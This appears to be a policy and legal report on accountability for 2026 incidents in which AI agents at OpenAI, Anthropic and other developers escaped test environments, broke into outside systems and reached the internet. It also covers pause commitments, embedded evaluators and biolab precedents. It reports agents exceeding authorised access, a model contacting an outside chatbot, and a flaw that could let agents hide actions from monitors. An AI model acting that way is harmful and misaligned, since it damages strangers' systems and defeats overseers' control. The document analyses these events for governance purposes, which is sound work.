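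During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, and it now trains its frontier models in what it calls an "offline world" of saved web pages. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they found a difficult one. OpenAI will restore internet access when better safeguards "justify" it, but it has not explained what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier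 model training*.

In August OpenAI described new controls meant to prevent one compromised component from opening a path to the internet, but it resumed training that month before it had finished installing them. In the September incident, a configuration error was enough to open such a path. OpenAI's judgement that training could safely continue, which no outsider had to approve, looks too optimistic in hindsight.

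OpenAI reacted more strongly the second time. In July it resumed cyber tests two days after finding that agents had seized control of an internal service. In September, after a model contacted an outside chatbot, it stopped frontier training for 11 days. The company may have learned from July, but by September several state attorneys general were also investigating it, so its response is weak evidence of how it would act without outside scrutiny.

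OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a policy statement of 18 November, still cited Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic wrote in its August post on alignment and security that it had halted external cyber evaluations, the kind of test in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

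Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a precaution rather than a sanction.

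| Developer (2026) | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; some other work for longer | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | The model did not meet safety standards |
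| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations; riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Improving security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, not an incident |

In each case the company itself decided when to stop, and no outsider had the power to block a restart.

Less is public about the other large developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Engadget also mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI, but Google's corrective measures are less well documented than OpenAI's.

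### What the safety frameworks require when a safeguard fails

The leading developers each publish a safety framework, which mostly sets conditions for going ahead with a model. The frameworks are much vaguer about what must happen if a safeguard later fails.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* addresses inadequate safeguards with "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". The company could meet that commitment by discussing the safeguards without changing them. Review is also optional under its November policy, which says decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

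OpenAI's internal checks are also hard to assess from outside. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the attack, the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the new laws, covers severe harm from developing and storing models as well as from releasing them. According to a secondary summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also has an incident response plan under which teams look for the root cause, assess the impact and work to contain the problem. These repair procedures are sensible, but they don't specify how serious a failure must be before a whole training programme stops.

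The most concrete rule is in the August post. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". This reverses the default of 27 June, when on-call staff advised letting a run continue after an alert. OpenAI also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a run should stop about an hour after detection. In July the agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. If the monitors had detected the activity, a one-hour limit might have prevented most of the damage.

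OpenAI announced this rule in a blog post and said it would update its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. The update matters because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but may not cover promises made elsewhere.

OpenAI has also proposed requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By October it was using early versions to decide whether training could proceed.

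Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company would "aim" to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model's dangerous capabilities posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This is weaker than a duty to share it, and it depends on what the model can do, so a sandbox failure might never trigger it.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

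In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised unconditionally to pause whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the unconditional promise, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

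The company's reason was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is partly right, since a pause at one company doesn't contain a rival's agents. But the argument applies better to catastrophic risk from the whole industry than to a lapse at one company. When a developer's own agents are breaking into strangers' computers, stopping them helps those strangers whatever its competitors do.

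Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, so it may still have been willing to pause after giving up the obligation to do so. Accountability depends on the obligation, because outsiders can hold a company to a pause only if it has promised one.

### Commitments the companies made together

A joint commitment could solve the competitive problem if every developer accepted the same limits and could see that the others were keeping to them. President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one such commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

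A company that broke the accord while telling customers it was complying might still face a deception claim like California's against OpenAI. The accord has also had some practical effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it let outside assessors in.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such sharing could have been useful in July. Anthropic began searching its records 18 days after OpenAI found that agents had seized one of its services, and an early private warning might have started that search more than two weeks sooner. But no regulator enforces the agreement by punishing members that keep incidents to themselves.

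On 4 September the state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws proposed a further pact, which they called a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework. The companies would negotiate it among themselves and third parties would verify it, according to KTVU. The legislators presented it as a stopgap and named no penalty for a breach. The most likely penalty is that the other companies would abandon their own limits. That might deter a company from cheating, but if it cheated anyway, the public would suffer much of the harm.

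Verification would be difficult too. In late November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced, but suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

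### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and see its internal systems. In September Anthropic pledged to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge with "employee-like access".

In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI gave one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research on-site access to internal code, documents and some staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the review ended.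 OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
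| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

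These terms give assessors far less access than an employee has. If an employee approaches Apollo's assessors without prior approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

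The scope of the assessments is a bigger limitation. As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example, but its first assignment is a single training run. An assessor may therefore discover that a model misbehaves without learning whether managers ignored an alert about it.

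The evaluators' only sanction is publicity. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot stop a training run or impose any other penalty. Outside scrutiny also depends on employees' willingness to talk. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed told its oversight bodies that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

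### Speed, expertise and judging one's own case

The three legislators gave the main argument for voluntary measures when they wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, and that developers had the technical expertise. Events in 2026 support both points. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after discovering its part in the July attack, while California took almost four months to sue. Government inspectors would have struggled to match OpenAI's teams of hacking agents, which found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by many websites, and problems in the company's own systems.

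Companies can also change their procedures before any finding of fault. By mid-September OpenAI was introducing a new process for employees to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australia's parliament that the company had made its incident reporting immediate (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Anyone who receives OpenAI's next notice can check this claim by comparing the notice's date with the date of discovery.

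Critics reply that the company is judging its own case. It knows more than any outsider, but it also loses money and ground to its rivals every day it stays paused. OpenAI complains that stopping training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did so without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who in September joined the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

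Mathur reports that Amodei now wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, when the risk is unacceptable. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which makes the proposal partly self-interested but would address the objection that a careful company loses by stopping alone.

The need for speed is a much stronger reason to let developers decide for themselves when to stop than when to restart. A developer can halt a dangerous run long before an official has read the first report, and it should not need permission. Resuming is less urgent, and it is the decision on which the company's interests conflict most with those of outsiders. If an independent assessor had taken three days to check OpenAI's repairs in September, the pause would have lasted 14 days instead of 11.

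## Who inside the company answers for a failure?

OpenAI has not publicly said who ordered its August pause or who let cyber tests resume on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had seized an internal service. In 2026 the law gave outsiders few ways to hold whoever made these decisions responsible.

### Engineers without a licence to lose

AI research has no equivalent of a medical licence, which a doctor can lose for a serious enough mistake. Anyone a developer hires may design a test environment, and a researcher fired over a failure can start another job the following week.

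Professional licensing can let a state discipline individuals for a failure even without a criminal case. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. Prosecutors found no evidence of a crime, but Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of two structural engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan. Gillum had put his professional seal on the drawings and said he had relied on Duncan to check them. A state appeals court rejected that defence in 1988, because under Missouri law an engineer who seals a plan takes responsibility for it.

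The seal also lets an engineer block an unsafe design, because the builder cannot go ahead without her approval and she has a strong reason to withhold it. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that nobody needed to stop OpenAI's test had no comparable role.

Licensing AI researchers would be difficult. Many engineers in American industry work without a licence, because state laws exempt manufacturers' employees. The national council that writes the licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. A licensing board also needs an agreed standard of competent work, and developers are still working out what makes a test environment safe.

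Professional codes of ethics are the nearest substitute. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) requires its members to avoid harm, including unintended harm, and to report signs of risk in a system, which may mean blowing the whistle if managers do nothing. Its code also calls for "extraordinary care" in finding the risks of machine-learning systems. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) tells members to put public safety first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. Under these codes, an ACM or IEEE member at OpenAI who understood the warning signs before July had a duty to speak up.

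The ACM and IEEE codes carry weak sanctions. ACM's most severe penalty is expulsion, and IEEE can censure, suspend or expel a member. Neither body can stop anyone from working, or sanction a researcher who never joined. The codes are probably more useful to an employee who wants to refuse an order and needs a written standard to cite.

A harsh penalty for the on-call staff would be hard to justify, because they worked under a default that let a run continue unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI reversed that default in August. Aviation regulators try to avoid punishing people for this kind of honest mistake, a policy known as just culture. The case for personal responsibility is stronger for the executives who set the default.

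### Three ways to make an executive responsible

Finance, food safety and accounting each have a legal method for attaching responsibility to a particular executive.

| | UK Senior Managers Regime | US responsible-corporate-officer doctrine | Sarbanes-Oxley certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Food and drug law, and some other public-welfare laws | Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
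| What identifies the person | A written statement of each manager's responsibilities | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | The signatures of the chief executive and chief financial officer |
| What the state must prove | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | A violation happened, and the officer had the power to prevent or correct it | For a criminal conviction, that the signer knew the report did not meet the requirements |
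| Possible sanction | A fine or a ban from senior roles | A fine or prison | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful false certification |

Britain introduced its regime in 2016, after regulators had struggled to show which bankers were responsible for the failures of the financial crisis. Its most relevant case began in 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new system and many of them could not use their accounts. A sister company had done much of the work under contract. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank supervised that contractor properly. The regulator did not need to show that he had been dishonest.

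The American doctrine is stricter. *United States v. Park* (1975) arose after federal inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. But officials had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt the arrangement worked. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem. An officer can escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

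Park paid a fine of $250, but the doctrine can lead to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated. Critics consider it unjust to imprison people without proof of knowledge. Prosecutors could not use the doctrine with the main US computer-crime law, because that law requires intent. Congress would first have to create an offence that does not require intent, such as running a hacking model on machines connected to strangers' computers.

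The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires executives to personally certify their company's financial reports and state that they have evaluated its internal controls. A chief executive who has to sign will usually ask subordinates for written assurances first. But it is hard to prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, formerly of HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over its accounting fraud.

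The British model seems to fit AI developers best. It would identify the executive in charge of containment in advance and protect that person if they had taken reasonable care. The executive could also be required to sign a certificate before each high-risk test, stating that staff had checked every route to the internet and that someone with the power to stop the run was watching. California's SB 53 penalizes only companies, so executives there face neither kind of duty.

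### Concealing a breach and suffering one

Two cases against heads of security suggest that American executives take a much greater personal risk by hiding a failure than by allowing one. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

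In the other case, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in 2023, after hackers had used the company's product to reach its customers. It accused them of misleading investors about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 but let one continue, over a statement about security on the company's website. The SEC dropped the remaining claim in November 2025. Even this case was mainly about what the company had told people, and no court punished Brown for the break-in.

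No prosecutor has accused anyone at OpenAI of concealment like Sullivan's. Slow or incomplete disclosure differs from paying witnesses to sign false statements during an investigation.

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the suit alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The suit concerns harm to chatbot users, not containment, but a state could try the same theory against an executive who made false promises about test safety. Executives can generally be personally liable under consumer-protection laws if they took part in a deception, or knew of it and could have stopped it.

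The California Attorney General blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's internal culture, which executives do more than anyone to shape, but has so far named no executive in the complaint. The state could still name individuals among the 100 unnamed defendants.

### What directors have to watch

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and so are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty of oversight. They breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for bringing serious risks to their attention, or if they have one and consciously ignore the warnings it produces. The claimant has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people it harmed.

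For decades these suits almost always failed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company followed some food-safety rules and its managers received worrying test results, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that the board of a company that makes only food must try to monitor whether the food is safe.

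Boeing's shareholders used the same argument after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. They said the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and had treated the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. A judge allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise. The directors lost time and reputation, but insurers paid the whole settlement. Boeing itself faced a separate criminal case.

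Containment is arguably as central to a developer of hacking-capable models as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. But courts have been reluctant to apply the duty to computer security. SolarWinds' shareholders sued its directors because the board had apparently heard nothing about cybersecurity for more than two years before the company discovered the attack. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the directors had broken no law and the harm came from outside criminals. An AI developer would find it harder to blame outsiders, since its own agents broke in.

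OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which probably defeats any claim that the board made no attempt at oversight. Shareholders would then have to show that directors knew of warnings and consciously ignored them. So it matters whether anyone told the committee about the events of 5 July before testing restarted, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

Shareholders can demand certain company records before they sue. In *Marchand*, the minutes hurt the directors because they contained no regular discussion of food safety. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which makes those documents even more important. An AI company's board would need at least:

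- A written rule on which lapses in containment managers must report to the board, how quickly, and whether near misses count.
- Minutes showing that directors discussed those reports and what they asked for.
- The name of whoever approved each test without safeguards, and the reason.
- A record of what staff repaired before each restart and who checked it.
- A list of outside test environments, with evidence that somebody had inspected them.

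Such records help or hurt directors by showing how careful they were. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable, so companies should document their risk controls even for systems that exceed their limits. Officers need the records too, because a Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

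### When a contractor runs the test

Many of the 2026 break-ins happened in tests run with Irregular, a security company with about 35 employees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed such cases by early August, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether other clients were affected when a journalist asked in August.

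| Company | Its explanation | What it accepted or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open | Both companies could have checked the connections and watched the logs; stricter checks on vendors |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment | A review of how it agrees scope, isolation and stopping rules with outside testers |
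| Meta | It learned of the incident from Irregular | A full retrospective once it had the facts |
| Irregular | Human error, a misunderstanding and time pressure | Better monitoring and a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers |

The accounts mostly agree that Irregular set up the environment wrongly. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, has conceded that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The company had also given a fictional target a name that matched a real website.

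Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says the three incidents it disclosed in July each involved a different one. Three affected scenarios suggest a weakness in the whole process rather than a slip in choosing one name. Security experts criticised Irregular's account as "spin" that left out the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

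Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced runs. If the developers set those deadlines, they share the blame for a rushed setup. The low rate is a weak excuse, because a company that runs many thousands of simulations should expect rare events.

Under American law, a client is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. A homeowner does not have to pay when her plumber runs someone over on the way to the job. Three exceptions could apply to a developer:

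- The developer was careless itself, for example by choosing an unsuitable contractor or never checking its work.
- It kept control of part of the work and handled that part badly. Anthropic's prompt told the model it had no internet access and set no limits on where to look.
- The work carries a special danger unless someone takes precautions. In the English case *Bower v. Peate* (1876), a landowner had to pay when his contractor's digging damaged the house next door, because he had ordered work that was bound to threaten it.

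The last exception fits these tests well. A developer that orders an attack by a model without safeguards knows that the attack could reach strangers if the isolation fails, and the contractor's mistake here concerned the isolation. The main obstacle is again the type of harm, because American courts developed this exception for physical injury and damage, and a stolen database may not count. A victim would therefore do better to argue that the developer itself was careless, using Anthropic's own list of missed checks.

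The victim could sue both companies. In California, each defendant can be liable for all of a victim's economic loss, and the one that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. This protects victims if the contractor runs out of money. Irregular has raised $80 million, which is little compared with what a serious break-in could cost. Its contracts may also limit what it owes its customers, but their terms are not public. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

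The tester may be a government body rather than a contractor. In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and found 19 events in which they went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), the Institute identified the lack of explicit instructions on how the agents could use the internet as a possible cause. The Institute's monitoring caught the activity three days after the test began. Since the Institute chose the conditions, it would be odd to hold only the developer responsible.

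### Who has lost a job

OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*. Yet no developer is publicly known to have dismissed or disciplined anyone for letting such activity happen. Companies usually keep discipline private, so some may have disciplined staff without announcing it.

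The only known dismissals linked to the incidents are of three OpenAI safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. OpenAI says all three repeatedly broke its policies on sensitive information, in ways that went beyond their work with the outside group.

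OpenAI fired three researchers it had suspected of leaking secrets about the design of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how security staff examined their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. OpenAI says this was not the only reason for the firings. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, while a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

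In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. No independent body has decided who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know which conversations are forbidden will tend to avoid all of them, and outside investigators will then learn less. Anthropic explicitly allowed its staff to share confidential information with METR during its investigation, which is a simple way to reduce that fear.

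### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report that they reasonably believe the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Directors who receive these reports will find it hard to claim later that they did not know about a problem.

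An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show, on the ordinary civil standard, that her report was a contributing factor in how the company treated her. The company must then meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way for a legitimate reason.

Critics mainly object that too few people qualify for whistleblower protection. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover a software engineer who happened to notice an open internet connection.

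"Illusion" is too strong, because an older California law already protects employees who report a suspected legal violation to the government or to their managers. But a dangerous test setup may not break any law. An engineer who reports one then has to rely on SB 53, and a likely break-in at a single company may fall far short of what that law counts as a catastrophic risk.

Concerns that the three OpenAI researchers raised with managers might qualify for protection, but METR and Redwood Research are not on the Act's list of people an employee may tell. California could expand the list to include outside investigators whom the company has admitted, and extend the protection to contractors' staff. An Irregular employee who warned that a test was not properly isolated would have no protection under SB 53, because Irregular is not a frontier developer.

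## What followed when biological laboratories let pathogens escape?

A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens is the closest precedent for a developer that tests hacking models. Both keep something harmful to learn how to defend against it, and rely on barriers to protect people outside. Laboratories' barriers have failed many times, and official inquiries have examined some of those failures in more detail than anyone has yet examined the AI incidents of 2026.

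### Smallpox in Birmingham and SARS in Beijing

On 24 August 1978 doctors diagnosed smallpox in Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham. The world's last natural case had occurred in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

Parker worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory. Shooter's *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (1980), the official inquiry, concluded that she had undoubtedly caught a strain used there. It could not establish how the virus reached her, but judged the most likely route to be a service duct to a small room where she made telephone calls.

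The Birmingham laboratory had official approval. In February 1976 an inspector for a government advisory group spent half a day there, saw no work in progress in the smallpox room, and accepted the assurances of the laboratory's head, Professor Henry Bedson. The laboratory had no airlock or shower, but the group trusted Bedson's reputation and expected him to supervise a few named people. By 1978 a doctoral student who was not one of them was doing the experiments, and she told the inquiry that Bedson had never supervised her work with live virus. Staff did some of the work outside the safety cabinet. They were also hurrying to examine 22 extra strains, because smallpox research there was due to end that year. The approval required fresh clearance for significant changes, but nobody told the advisory group about the new arrangements.

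The university had also missed an earlier warning. In 1966 a photographer in the same studio was probably the first of 73 people to catch a milder form of smallpox. The university held no formal inquiry. Shooter concluded that the laboratory was probably the source of that infection too, and that an inquiry at the time might have revealed this.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, prosecuted the university over Parker's infection, but magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university said the verdict showed it was in no way at fault. Witnesses in court had disputed much of the inquiry's account, and nobody ever proved how the virus got out. Bedson had taken his own life in September 1978, before the inquiry could interview him.

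In 2004, officials in Beijing punished people for an escape of SARS, a severe lung disease, without knowing the exact route. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology caught the disease, although neither had entered the high-security laboratory where colleagues handled the live virus that year. According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, the most likely explanation is that staff tried to kill the virus with a method they had not properly tested, then used the treated virus in an ordinary laboratory.

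The outbreak infected 11 people, including two laboratory workers whose earlier infections were found only through blood tests. Health officials quarantined 862 contacts. One researcher developed a fever on 25 March, but doctors recognised SARS only in late April, after a nurse who had cared for her became seriously ill. The researcher's mother, who had also nursed her, died. The laboratory had failed to report unusual illness among its staff, according to Radio Free Asia's *Top Chinese Disease Expert Quits Over SARS Outbreak* (2004).

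CIDRAP's *China cancels SARS emergency measures* reported that Chinese and World Health Organization officials inspected the laboratory but could not determine exactly how the two researchers had caught the virus. The health ministry still classed the outbreak as a major incident caused by negligence. China Daily (2004) reported that five senior officials were punished and lost their posts, including Li Liming, director of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention.

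In both cases, the strain pointed to the laboratory and working practices were poor, but nobody could prove how the pathogen escaped. A government can remove its own officials without the proof that a criminal court needs. Politics probably also mattered, because China's government had faced heavy criticism for its handling of the much larger SARS epidemic of 2003.

### Two operators and one drain at Pirbright

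On 2 August 2007 a vet visiting a farm in Surrey suspected foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely affects people but spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep. The disease reached eight farms, according to Anderson's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (2008). The government culled the animals there and banned livestock movements nationwide, and the last European export restrictions lasted until 31 December. The Organic Research Centre's *Pirbright FMD report* (2020), a campaigning source, cites an estimate that the outbreak cost British farmers £100 million.

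The virus came from nearby Pirbright, where two organisations shared a site. The Institute for Animal Health did research, largely with public money, and Merial Animal Health made vaccines commercially. Both had been using the same strain. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five points in its genetic sequence and from the Institute's at six, which was too close to identify with confidence which organisation was the source. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, thought the most likely cause was waste from Merial that leaked from old drains into the soil, where contractors' vehicles may have picked it up.

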